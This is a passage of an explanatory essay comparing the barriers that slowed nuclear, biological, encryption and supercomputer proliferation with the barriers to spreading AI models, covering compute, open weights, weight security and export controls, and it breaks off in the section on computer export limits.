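# The barriers that slowed the spread of dangerous technology, and how far they hold for AI

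## What does it mean for AI to proliferate?

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A nuclear reactor can light a city or make plutonium for a bomb, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine factory can also grow them for a weapon. The term has a legal meaning in export control. The European Union's summary of its own rules, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, applies it to any item with both civil and military uses, and counts software and technology as items alongside physical goods. The EU's list covers nuclear materials, computers, lasers and marine equipment, among other things. The American definition, in BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, also names terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. (BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs most US export controls.)

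Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. Most readers know the word from nuclear weapons, and many writers on AI have borrowed nuclear ideas along with it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. These works compare the two technologies partly because both are dual-use and could cause harm on a large scale. They also list differences: AI is software, it has uses across the whole economy, and private companies lead its development. A developer can publish a finished AI model for anyone to copy, which matters a great deal for proliferation and has no close parallel in nuclear history.

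Four barriers have traditionally slowed the spread of dangerous technology:

- **Secrecy** keeps the method, or the finished product, away from people who would copy it.
- **Expensive hardware** comes from few suppliers and is hard to hide, so governments can track it or block its sale.
- **Specialised knowledge** takes years to acquire. Part of it is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice or from other practitioners and that written instructions do not fully convey.
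- **Capital** limits the field to those who can pay for everything else.

The barriers reinforce one another. An outsider who doesn't know the method spends more on trial and error, and one without money cannot hire people who already know it.

### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. During training, developers start with random weights, feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and let a program repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights so that the model's predictions improve. Running the finished model, as when someone types a question and gets an answer, is called inference.

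Both use compute, which can mean either the amount of calculation or the chips that perform it. Researchers measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The chips are specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers use large fleets of them for research, training and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*.

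Training a model takes far more chips than running a single copy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. By contrast, the chipmaker AMD (2026) ran Kimi K3 on eight data-centre chips, filling about two-thirds of each chip's memory, and tested it on a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model's weights, of which there are about 2.8 trillion. The file takes up roughly 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

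Memory sets the minimum here. Kimi K3 uses only about 100 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, but different fragments call on different weights, so all of them have to be loaded. AMD made no claims about speed, and a company with millions of customers needs vastly more than eight chips. The two figures also belong to different models. But the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives the same rough picture for a single frontier model: 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train it, and only a few to run it. (The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given time.)

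The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In *Kimi K3*, the description of its model, Moonshot offers the full weights for research, deployment and further development. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that there are intermediate arrangements. Some developers of open-weight models also publish their data and code. Someone who downloads only the weights can run the model but may not have what they need to reproduce it.

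A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). If it publishes the weights, it has none of these powers over downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can train it further for a new purpose (fine-tuning), remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and pass it on. Open release has benefits, including private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that it comes with "no undo button".

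### Three things that can spread

The spread of AI may mean the use of a model through a service, possession of its weights, or the ability to build such a model. Different barriers limit each one. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) accordingly propose separate safeguards: controlled access for a limited set of users, security for the weights, and security for the algorithmic insights behind them.

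When people use a model through a service, the hardware and capital barriers almost disappear, because the developer has already paid for the chips and sells their output in small amounts. The remaining barrier is the developer's decision about whom to serve and what to offer them. OpenAI, for example, judged that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in software and devise new attacks on well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) that the company therefore opened the model first to trusted cybersecurity organisations and restricted advanced cyber tasks. Customers have only the access the developer allows, and the developer can withdraw it at any time. This control lasts only while only the developer has the weights.

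If a developer has not published a model's weights, the barrier to getting a copy is secrecy, maintained by computer security. How well it holds depends on the attacker. Zhang summarises a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that sorts attackers into five tiers. The second tier covers a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions. Defences that stop the lone attacker may do little against such an institution. Once the weights are public, the main remaining barrier is access to the chips needed to run the model.

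**The ability to build a model.** All four barriers apply here, because building a model takes tens of thousands of chips, the money to buy and power them, researchers who know how to use them, and methods that the leading developers no longer publish. Trade data suggest that some buyers are getting around the hardware barrier. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds this consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. The evidence is circumstantial, and buyers can use such chips to run models as well as to train them. If this reading is right, the barrier is significant enough that people go to great trouble to get around it, but they still succeed on a large scale.

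People who can build an AI model can also build its successor, while those who only have a copy fall further behind the frontier each month unless they can improve it or someone publishes a better one.

The boundaries between using a model, having a copy of it and being able to build one are not strict. A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation, and so gain part of the ability to build one. Barnett raises the more serious possibility of a model that could automate AI research. Running it would rapidly improve methods, so anyone with a copy would also have much of what they need to build the next model.

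### The frontier and a fixed capability

Is powerful AI getting harder to obtain, or easier? Both, and the reason is simplest to see in the model that Pilz and colleagues set out. Suppose a developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price-performance of hardware, written *f_h*, determines how much compute that money buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, *f_a*, determines how much performance the compute yields. Performance is then

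*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

As chips get cheaper per calculation and researchers find better methods, the investment needed for a given level of AI performance falls. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect.

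A dangerous ability, "Capability X", might appear once performance passes a certain level. At first nobody can afford to reach that level. Then the largest investors can, later a mid-sized company, and finally an individual, by which time the largest investors have moved on to something better. This simple version assumes that everyone's budget stays constant. In reality, the leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, so the cost of reaching the frontier has risen while the cost of reaching each earlier level has fallen.

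In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know how fast AI is approaching human-level generality has a *frontier target*, and can concentrate on the few largest and most expensive systems. A government that worries AI could help a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage has a *fixed-capability target*, because the danger begins at a set level of ability and remains when better models appear.

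To illustrate the difference, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the large stockpiles and the enrichment plants. Eventually, anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology did not develop that way, but the resources needed for a given AI capability are shrinking in a similar way. In Toner's view, export controls on chips cannot stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but they could plausibly limit how many players can build a world-class computing cluster. Toner concludes that governments should use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare defences, rather than try to stop the spread for good.

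Some people object that the frontier is what counts even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this may partly work in some cases. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why it may not work in others. First, some fields may favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. For example, even a very good protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design. Second, the leaders lose their advantage where better performance stops being useful, and everyone else catches up.

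A fixed capability doesn't have to appear first in a frontier model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they name biological design tools like AlphaFold as a possible exception.

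### Who faces which barrier

"Bad actors" is too loose a category for judging whether a barrier works. Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The twelve AI developers whose safety policies Zhang surveyed vary in how precisely they describe attackers. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute, while others say little more than "terrorists" or do not describe the attacker at all.

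A rival great power has money, scientists and intelligence services that can attempt the most ambitious kind of theft. It is most likely to lack chips, because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. It probably also wants frontier models, since an old model is little help against a competitor with a new one. A middle power depends on the same factories and has fewer researchers; Barnett notes that relatively few people anywhere can meaningfully advance the frontier. Open weights can give such a country a strong model despite these limits, but they don't give it the means to make the next one.

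An ordinary company can hire engineers and rent chips. It lacks the leading developers' budgets and unpublished methods, but for most purposes it doesn't need to build a frontier model because it can pay to use one.

A criminal group usually needs a fixed capability. It wants a model that is good enough for the job and that nobody monitors, and an open-weight model on rented hardware is both. A lone person can get the same model. Few individuals could buy the eight data-centre chips that AMD used for Kimi K3, but cloud companies rent out such machines by the hour. A lone person is more likely to lack the skill, materials and helpers to act on what the model produces than access to the model.

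## What slowed the spread of nuclear and biological weapons?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. About two dozen other countries keep some ability to build them, according to the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk. Almost every other major invention of the 1940s, including the jet engine and the electronic computer, has spread around the world.

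All four barriers made it harder for states to get nuclear weapons, but some were much bigger obstacles than others. Biological weapons are a useful comparison because hardware and money matter much less for them.

### Secrecy

Scientists were the first to keep nuclear research secret. In 1939, soon after the discovery of fission (splitting an atomic nucleus, which releases energy), the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues outside Germany to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions, so that Nazi scientists would not pursue them. Hatz cites a historical study by Katja Grace that rates Szilard's success as limited or ambiguous. The campaign probably helped later censorship develop, and it made physicists more aware of how others could use their work.

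The US Army then took over. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required. The project also used guards, code names, background checks, misinformation and a hidden budget. The main history of this system is Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* (2021). According to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), which discusses the book, Groves later admitted to Congress that the censors had been better at keeping the project from journalists, allies and legislators than at catching spies. One of those spies was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

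On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report described the secret laboratories and production sites and the basic physics of the bomb. Officials hoped it would satisfy the public's curiosity and keep people from looking for more. They released the physics because much of it was not very secret, and withheld most of the engineering, which was harder to work out. Many readers wrongly concluded that the bomb depended on some hidden principle of atomic science.

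A Russian translation of the Smyth Report appeared in 1946, and Soviet bomb designers read it. They could learn from it that the Americans had produced two different bomb materials. Censorship could not have hidden the fact that a bomb was possible, because the explosions had already proved it.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a legal category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, writes that Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was working on the bill, and that without the leak the category might never have existed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had argued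 for focusing more on controlling nuclear materials than on controlling knowledge in documents.

The government soon began releasing much of what the law protected. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which promoted civilian nuclear power abroad, officials declassified research that helped fill sixteen volumes for a 1955 conference in Geneva. A second conference in 1958 produced thirty-three more.

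Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two of the historians in the roundtable, conclude from Wellerstein's book that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb little, if at all. The timing suggests that it helped more. In 1949 American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first test came within months of their report, and Fuchs had supplied a diagram and a detailed description of the American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, maintained that this had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had an obvious interest in giving the credit to Soviet scientists, but his account is believable because even Soviet glue, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to establish the properties of their own materials.

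By 1979 the government was struggling to say what was still secret. One of its lawyers admitted that "nobody really knew, and nobody could know, what was out there." Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had worked out the basic arrangement of a hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedia articles. When *The Progressive*, a radical magazine, prepared to publish his article, the government sued to stop it. The lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed parts of it. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a technical report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government dropped the case.

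The *Progressive* case is good evidence that a determined amateur can piece together the general idea behind a weapon from scattered public facts. It does little to show that secrecy was useless, since Morland had only a sketch and was nowhere near having a weapon. Wellerstein says he does not know whether nuclear secrecy works overall, but concludes that the value of "secrets" seems overblown.

### Fissile material

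The scarce ingredient of a nuclear weapon is fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains very little of the usable kind, and plutonium barely exists in nature. A country therefore has to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the usable kind, or make plutonium in a reactor and reprocess the used fuel to extract it.

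Both routes require large-scale industry. MacKenzie notes in *Knowing Machines* that making the material has typically cost far more, needed far more staff and been far more visible than designing the weapon. At Hanford, in Washington State, as many as 45,000 people at a time worked on building the reactors that would make plutonium for the Manhattan Project.

This gave governments something physical to control. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed. The line between peaceful and military use is less firm in practice than the fairly hard one the paper describes. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing fuel, as the paper argues, but the international rules allow enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a patient government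 can come very close to a weapon without breaking them.

The barrier weakened as enrichment equipment became more compact. Modern plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium atoms from the heavier ones. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor to URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Pakistan used the technology in its weapons programme, and Khan later ran a black market whose customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls were designed on the assumption that the sellers would be governments and established companies, and Khan's network bypassed both.

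Khan's customers had mixed results. North Korea built nuclear weapons, but it made its first ones from plutonium, which doesn't require centrifuges. Libya never came close, although Khan apparently promised it a complete production system. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated such a system. The country had a record of buying advanced weapons that nobody in its armed forces could use. Even with all the equipment, it would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon.

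### Money

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, a good part of it because the Americans did not know what would work. They developed several ways of making fissile material in parallel, along with two types of bomb. Governments that ran later programmes knew that both types had worked and could put their money into one material and one design. The Soviet Union, for instance, was confident enough to concentrate on plutonium first.

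By the 1960s the expected cost was much lower. A study at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, estimated that plants to make plutonium for a small arsenal would cost about $60 million to build and perhaps $10 million a year to run. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told President Kennedy in 1963 that the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a further factor of two to five.

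These were only estimates, and actual programmes tended to grow larger than planned. In 1944 British planners imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff working on both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. China's programme took about nine years and involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who received basic training in finding and refining uranium.

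Even so, poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that its people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary. The cost was high enough to rule out private groups and to make any government think hard, but it could not stop a government that was willing to impose hardship on its people.

### Can a bomb be designed from public information?

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to measure how much protection secrecy about bomb design gave. The name referred to the unknown country that might be next to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The weapon had to be one that would give a small country real influence in foreign affairs, even if the country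 built only a few.

The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that published newly declassified records of the experiment, describes how carefully the laboratory isolated the participants. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it more interesting. After about three person-years of work they had a final design, and in April 1967 the laboratory held a hypothetical test. James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them afterwards that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

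People often cite the experiment as proof that designing a bomb is easy. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that the public record did not even show that the design would have worked. Censors had blacked out most of the report. In the sentences that survived, the laboratory's reviewers found that their own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' numbers, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed that the explosion would have been no more than a few kilotons, if it happened at all. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15.)

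The records released in 2025 weaken this objection. In an introduction to the secret briefings that followed the experiment, Frank called it a success, and a State Department notice described the design as workable. Neither judgment was independent, since Frank had edited the original report and the State Department official was relying on a briefing. But Wellerstein had written that nothing in the summary report implied that anyone except the young physicists believed in the design, and at least one experienced weapons designer apparently did. The bomb would most likely have exploded, though outsiders cannot judge with what force.

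Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use a major laboratory's computers, though not its secret programs. The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design gave little protection against a state with good physicists. But the three designed a bomb without building one, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how hard it is to turn a design into a working weapon.

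### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines that second problem. It contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can write down in words, equations or diagrams and anyone can copy. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the concept of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Most people who can do it could not explain how, and nobody learns it from a manual.

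Such knowledge spreads slowly, and it can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if the nuclear states stopped designing and making weapons for two generations, their successors would have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, even if they had all the documents.

The Manhattan Project supports the argument. Its physicists expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. In an article about their research in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

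MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even their best computer models only approximated reality, and that they relied on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. According to Dennis, turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and the United States had only about fifty people at this level at the height of the Cold War.

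The most persuasive evidence comes from countries that had instructions for building a bomb and still struggled. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. Britain still needed five years to produce a bomb, longer than the original American project had taken, and had to change the design. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete, tested design, yet Pakistan needed several years to master it.

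Even an American laboratory with access to everything Los Alamos had written down had trouble building nuclear weapons. Livermore opened in 1952, and its first two nuclear tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Inexperience was only part of the problem, because Livermore was also trying out unfamiliar designs and materials.

Iraq tried to buy machines that could do the work of skilled people. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, collected the published literature, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. By 1991 it still had no bomb. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had ended its hopes of using a reactor and pushed it towards the harder task of enriching uranium. MacKenzie also points to a shortage of skilled people, which held back both the enrichment and the weapon design. Iraqi engineers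 had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was ready to build.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several limits to their argument. Nearly every country on their list had to produce its own fissile material, so the length of a programme doesn't show how long the design work took. Some of the weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress the limits of computer models. Civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work use some of the same skills, so a newcomer can learn those without contact with a bomb programme. All the well-documented programmes aimed at a sophisticated arsenal, so their history may make one crude device seem harder to build than it is.

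The argument is convincing if it claims only that a lack of experience delays a programme, makes it more expensive and leads to failed attempts. Dennis calls this lack a "show slower", and a government with enough patience overcomes it.

### Biological weapons

Very few groups have tried to use biological weapons, even though germs and toxins occur in nature, a small sample of bacteria multiplies by itself, and much of the equipment for growing bacteria also has civilian uses. If hardware and money were the only barriers, biological weapons should be far more common than nuclear ones, and many groups should have used them successfully.

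The best-known attempt by a private group to make biological weapons was that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with thousands of followers, a lot of money and some scientifically trained members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with former senior members, including some in prison. In the early 1990s the group tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released its products several times. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease in people.

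The group did better with chemistry. It made the nerve agent sarin, which it used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both programmes had the same leader, money and willingness to kill, so these do not explain the difference. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of it to people and organisation. The chemical programme had a capable chemist, while the head of the biological programme had less suitable experience. The movement's strict hierarchy made such projects easy to start but their progress hard to judge honestly. Danzig and colleagues do not find the biological programme's failure reassuring, because Aum kept going through repeated accidents and setbacks, and another group with the same persistence might have had better luck.

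The Soviet Union had a far larger programme than Aum's, with tens of thousands of employees over decades, and it was the largest biological weapons programme in history. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argues that its results were modest for the effort. When the programme moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the staff needed years to get the process working, even with written procedures and help from people who had done it before. Living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings, so a method that works in one building may fail in another.

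Secrecy also makes it harder for a weapons programme to build expertise. Managers of the Soviet biological weapons programme split the work between institutes and restricted contact among them, which protected the programme from spies but kept its scientists from learning from one another. The American programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, let its specialists share more of what they knew, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says helped it solve problems.

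The Soviet Union mastered production despite these problems, as a leak showed in 1979, when anthrax from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Poor organisation and missing skills delayed the Soviet programme and defeated the one run by Aum, a private group.

This barrier can also weaken over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on the one technician with the "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built the technique into a standard machine, so scientists now only need to learn to use the machine. AI models might replace some other kinds of laboratory expertise, but they would have to cover every step of the work to make up for everything that Aum lacked.

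### Which barrier did the work?

In the early 1960s most experts expected the technical barriers to nuclear weapons to fall soon and the bomb to then spread widely. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. McNamara's study for the president listed eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

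Four of the eight went on to build the bomb: China, India, Israel and South Africa. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not, and it is very hard to argue that these wealthy countries with strong scientific institutions were less capable. Technical difficulty cannot explain why Pakistan has nuclear weapons and Japan does not. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that the great majority of governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages, decided against the bomb and almost always stuck to that decision.

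Governments worked to discourage other states from seeking nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise of disarmament by those that had it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

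The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, alarmed the major powers into doing more. Exporting countries agreed on lists of sensitive equipment that they would sell only under inspection, and later, countries that broke the rules faced sanctions. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and the motive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have since built them, and South Africa dismantled its six.

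This political effort depended on unusual conditions. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's summary, that the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other, because both then had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small.

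Some countries wanted the bomb and failed to get it, so political choices alone do not explain why nuclear weapons spread slowly. According to the political scientist Hymans (2012), at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 definitively failed, and the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. Hymans blames the rulers of developing countries, who interfered with their scientists and undermined their professional standards. Many of the countries that wanted the bomb were therefore bad at building it, and the countries that could have built it easily mostly did not try.

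Technical obstacles also gave other governments time to respond. A programme that needs ten years and several large plants gives them a chance to notice it and to threaten the country responsible or offer it something better, but they sometimes miss that chance. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's covert programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea and Romania both extracted plutonium in secret. The IAEA responded with stricter inspections, but those apply only in countries that agree to them.

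Treaties and alliances do little to restrain a terrorist group, which has no territory to defend and no trade to lose. The most important barrier for such a group is the difficulty of getting fissile material. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen material could make a crude bomb using ordinary tools. Edward Teller dismissed the idea as a myth, and Taylor later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that the group would need experts in several fields. Nobody is known to have tried, so the disagreement remains open. That is a good reason to guard fissile material closely, because a lack of expertise might not stop a group that obtained it.

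Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material to guard. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them, but Klyman and Piliero note that it has no inspection agency. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. The ban depends largely on the good faith of states, and the main protection against groups like Aum Shinrikyo has been the difficulty of the work.

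## Why did controls on encryption and fast computers give way?

The United States also spent decades trying to keep strong encryption and fast computers from its rivals. Both have military uses, but neither is a weapon, and both came to have enormous civilian markets. In 2000 the government dropped most of its controls on encryption. Between 1991 and 2002 it raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence by a factor of almost a thousand.

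### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, it was used mainly by governments and armies, according to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court opinion on encryption exports. After the Second World War, serious encryption research needed special machines or computers that cost millions of dollars, so few people could do it outside agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications for the United States.

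Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret first had to share a key, which was practical for an embassy but not for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a key even if someone was listening to everything they sent. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA, which gives each user a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that is needed to decrypt it. The keys come from multiplying two very large prime numbers, which a computer does easily, but working out the primes from their product was far beyond any computer of the time.

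British government mathematicians had found much the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret. The secrecy gained them little time, because academics soon discovered the methods independently.

Encryption needed fast enough computers, as well as published methods, to spread widely. RSA, one of those methods, was too slow on the personal computers of the early 1980s, and the company that tried to sell it nearly went bankrupt. By the early 1990s, ordinary computers were fast enough to run it.

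American law treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In evidence quoted by the Ninth Circuit, a senior official said the spread of such products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States, and also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers. Companies could usually export only weak encryption, so many sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

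In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann, which they dropped in 1996. The export rules that followed covered code on a disk but not the same code printed on paper. Supporters of PGP published its code as a book, and volunteers outside the United States scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so the legal status of such books was uncertain.

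In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. He had described it in a mathematical paper, a computer program and a set of instructions in English. The department answered that all three needed a licence, and exempted the paper only after Bernstein sued. In December 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, but under its rules, posting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as an export. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, and applicants could not appeal to a court. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that these rules violated the right to free speech, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another and officials had almost unlimited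 discretion over who could publish it.

The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not a binding precedent (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). By then the government was already loosening its controls. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review, and let programmers post public source code online.

The lawsuits added pressure, but commerce was probably the stronger reason for the change. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it because they had read the same research. Other software qualified for an exemption if it was already available abroad, but encryption did not, so American companies lost sales to foreign products that the rules did not cover. While the controls lasted, they helped the NSA, because customers who settled for the weak export versions were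 easier to spy on.

### Raising the limit on computers

Computer controls began with much better prospects. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer exported to a communist country needed government approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, found few cases in which these countries had secretly acquired and used Western high-performance machines. The most powerful Soviet computer to enter series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could perform 94 million calculations per second. The American Cray-1 had a theoretical peak of 160 million in 1976. Some of the gap came from weak Soviet chipmaking, but the controls kept Soviet buyers from making up for it with imports.

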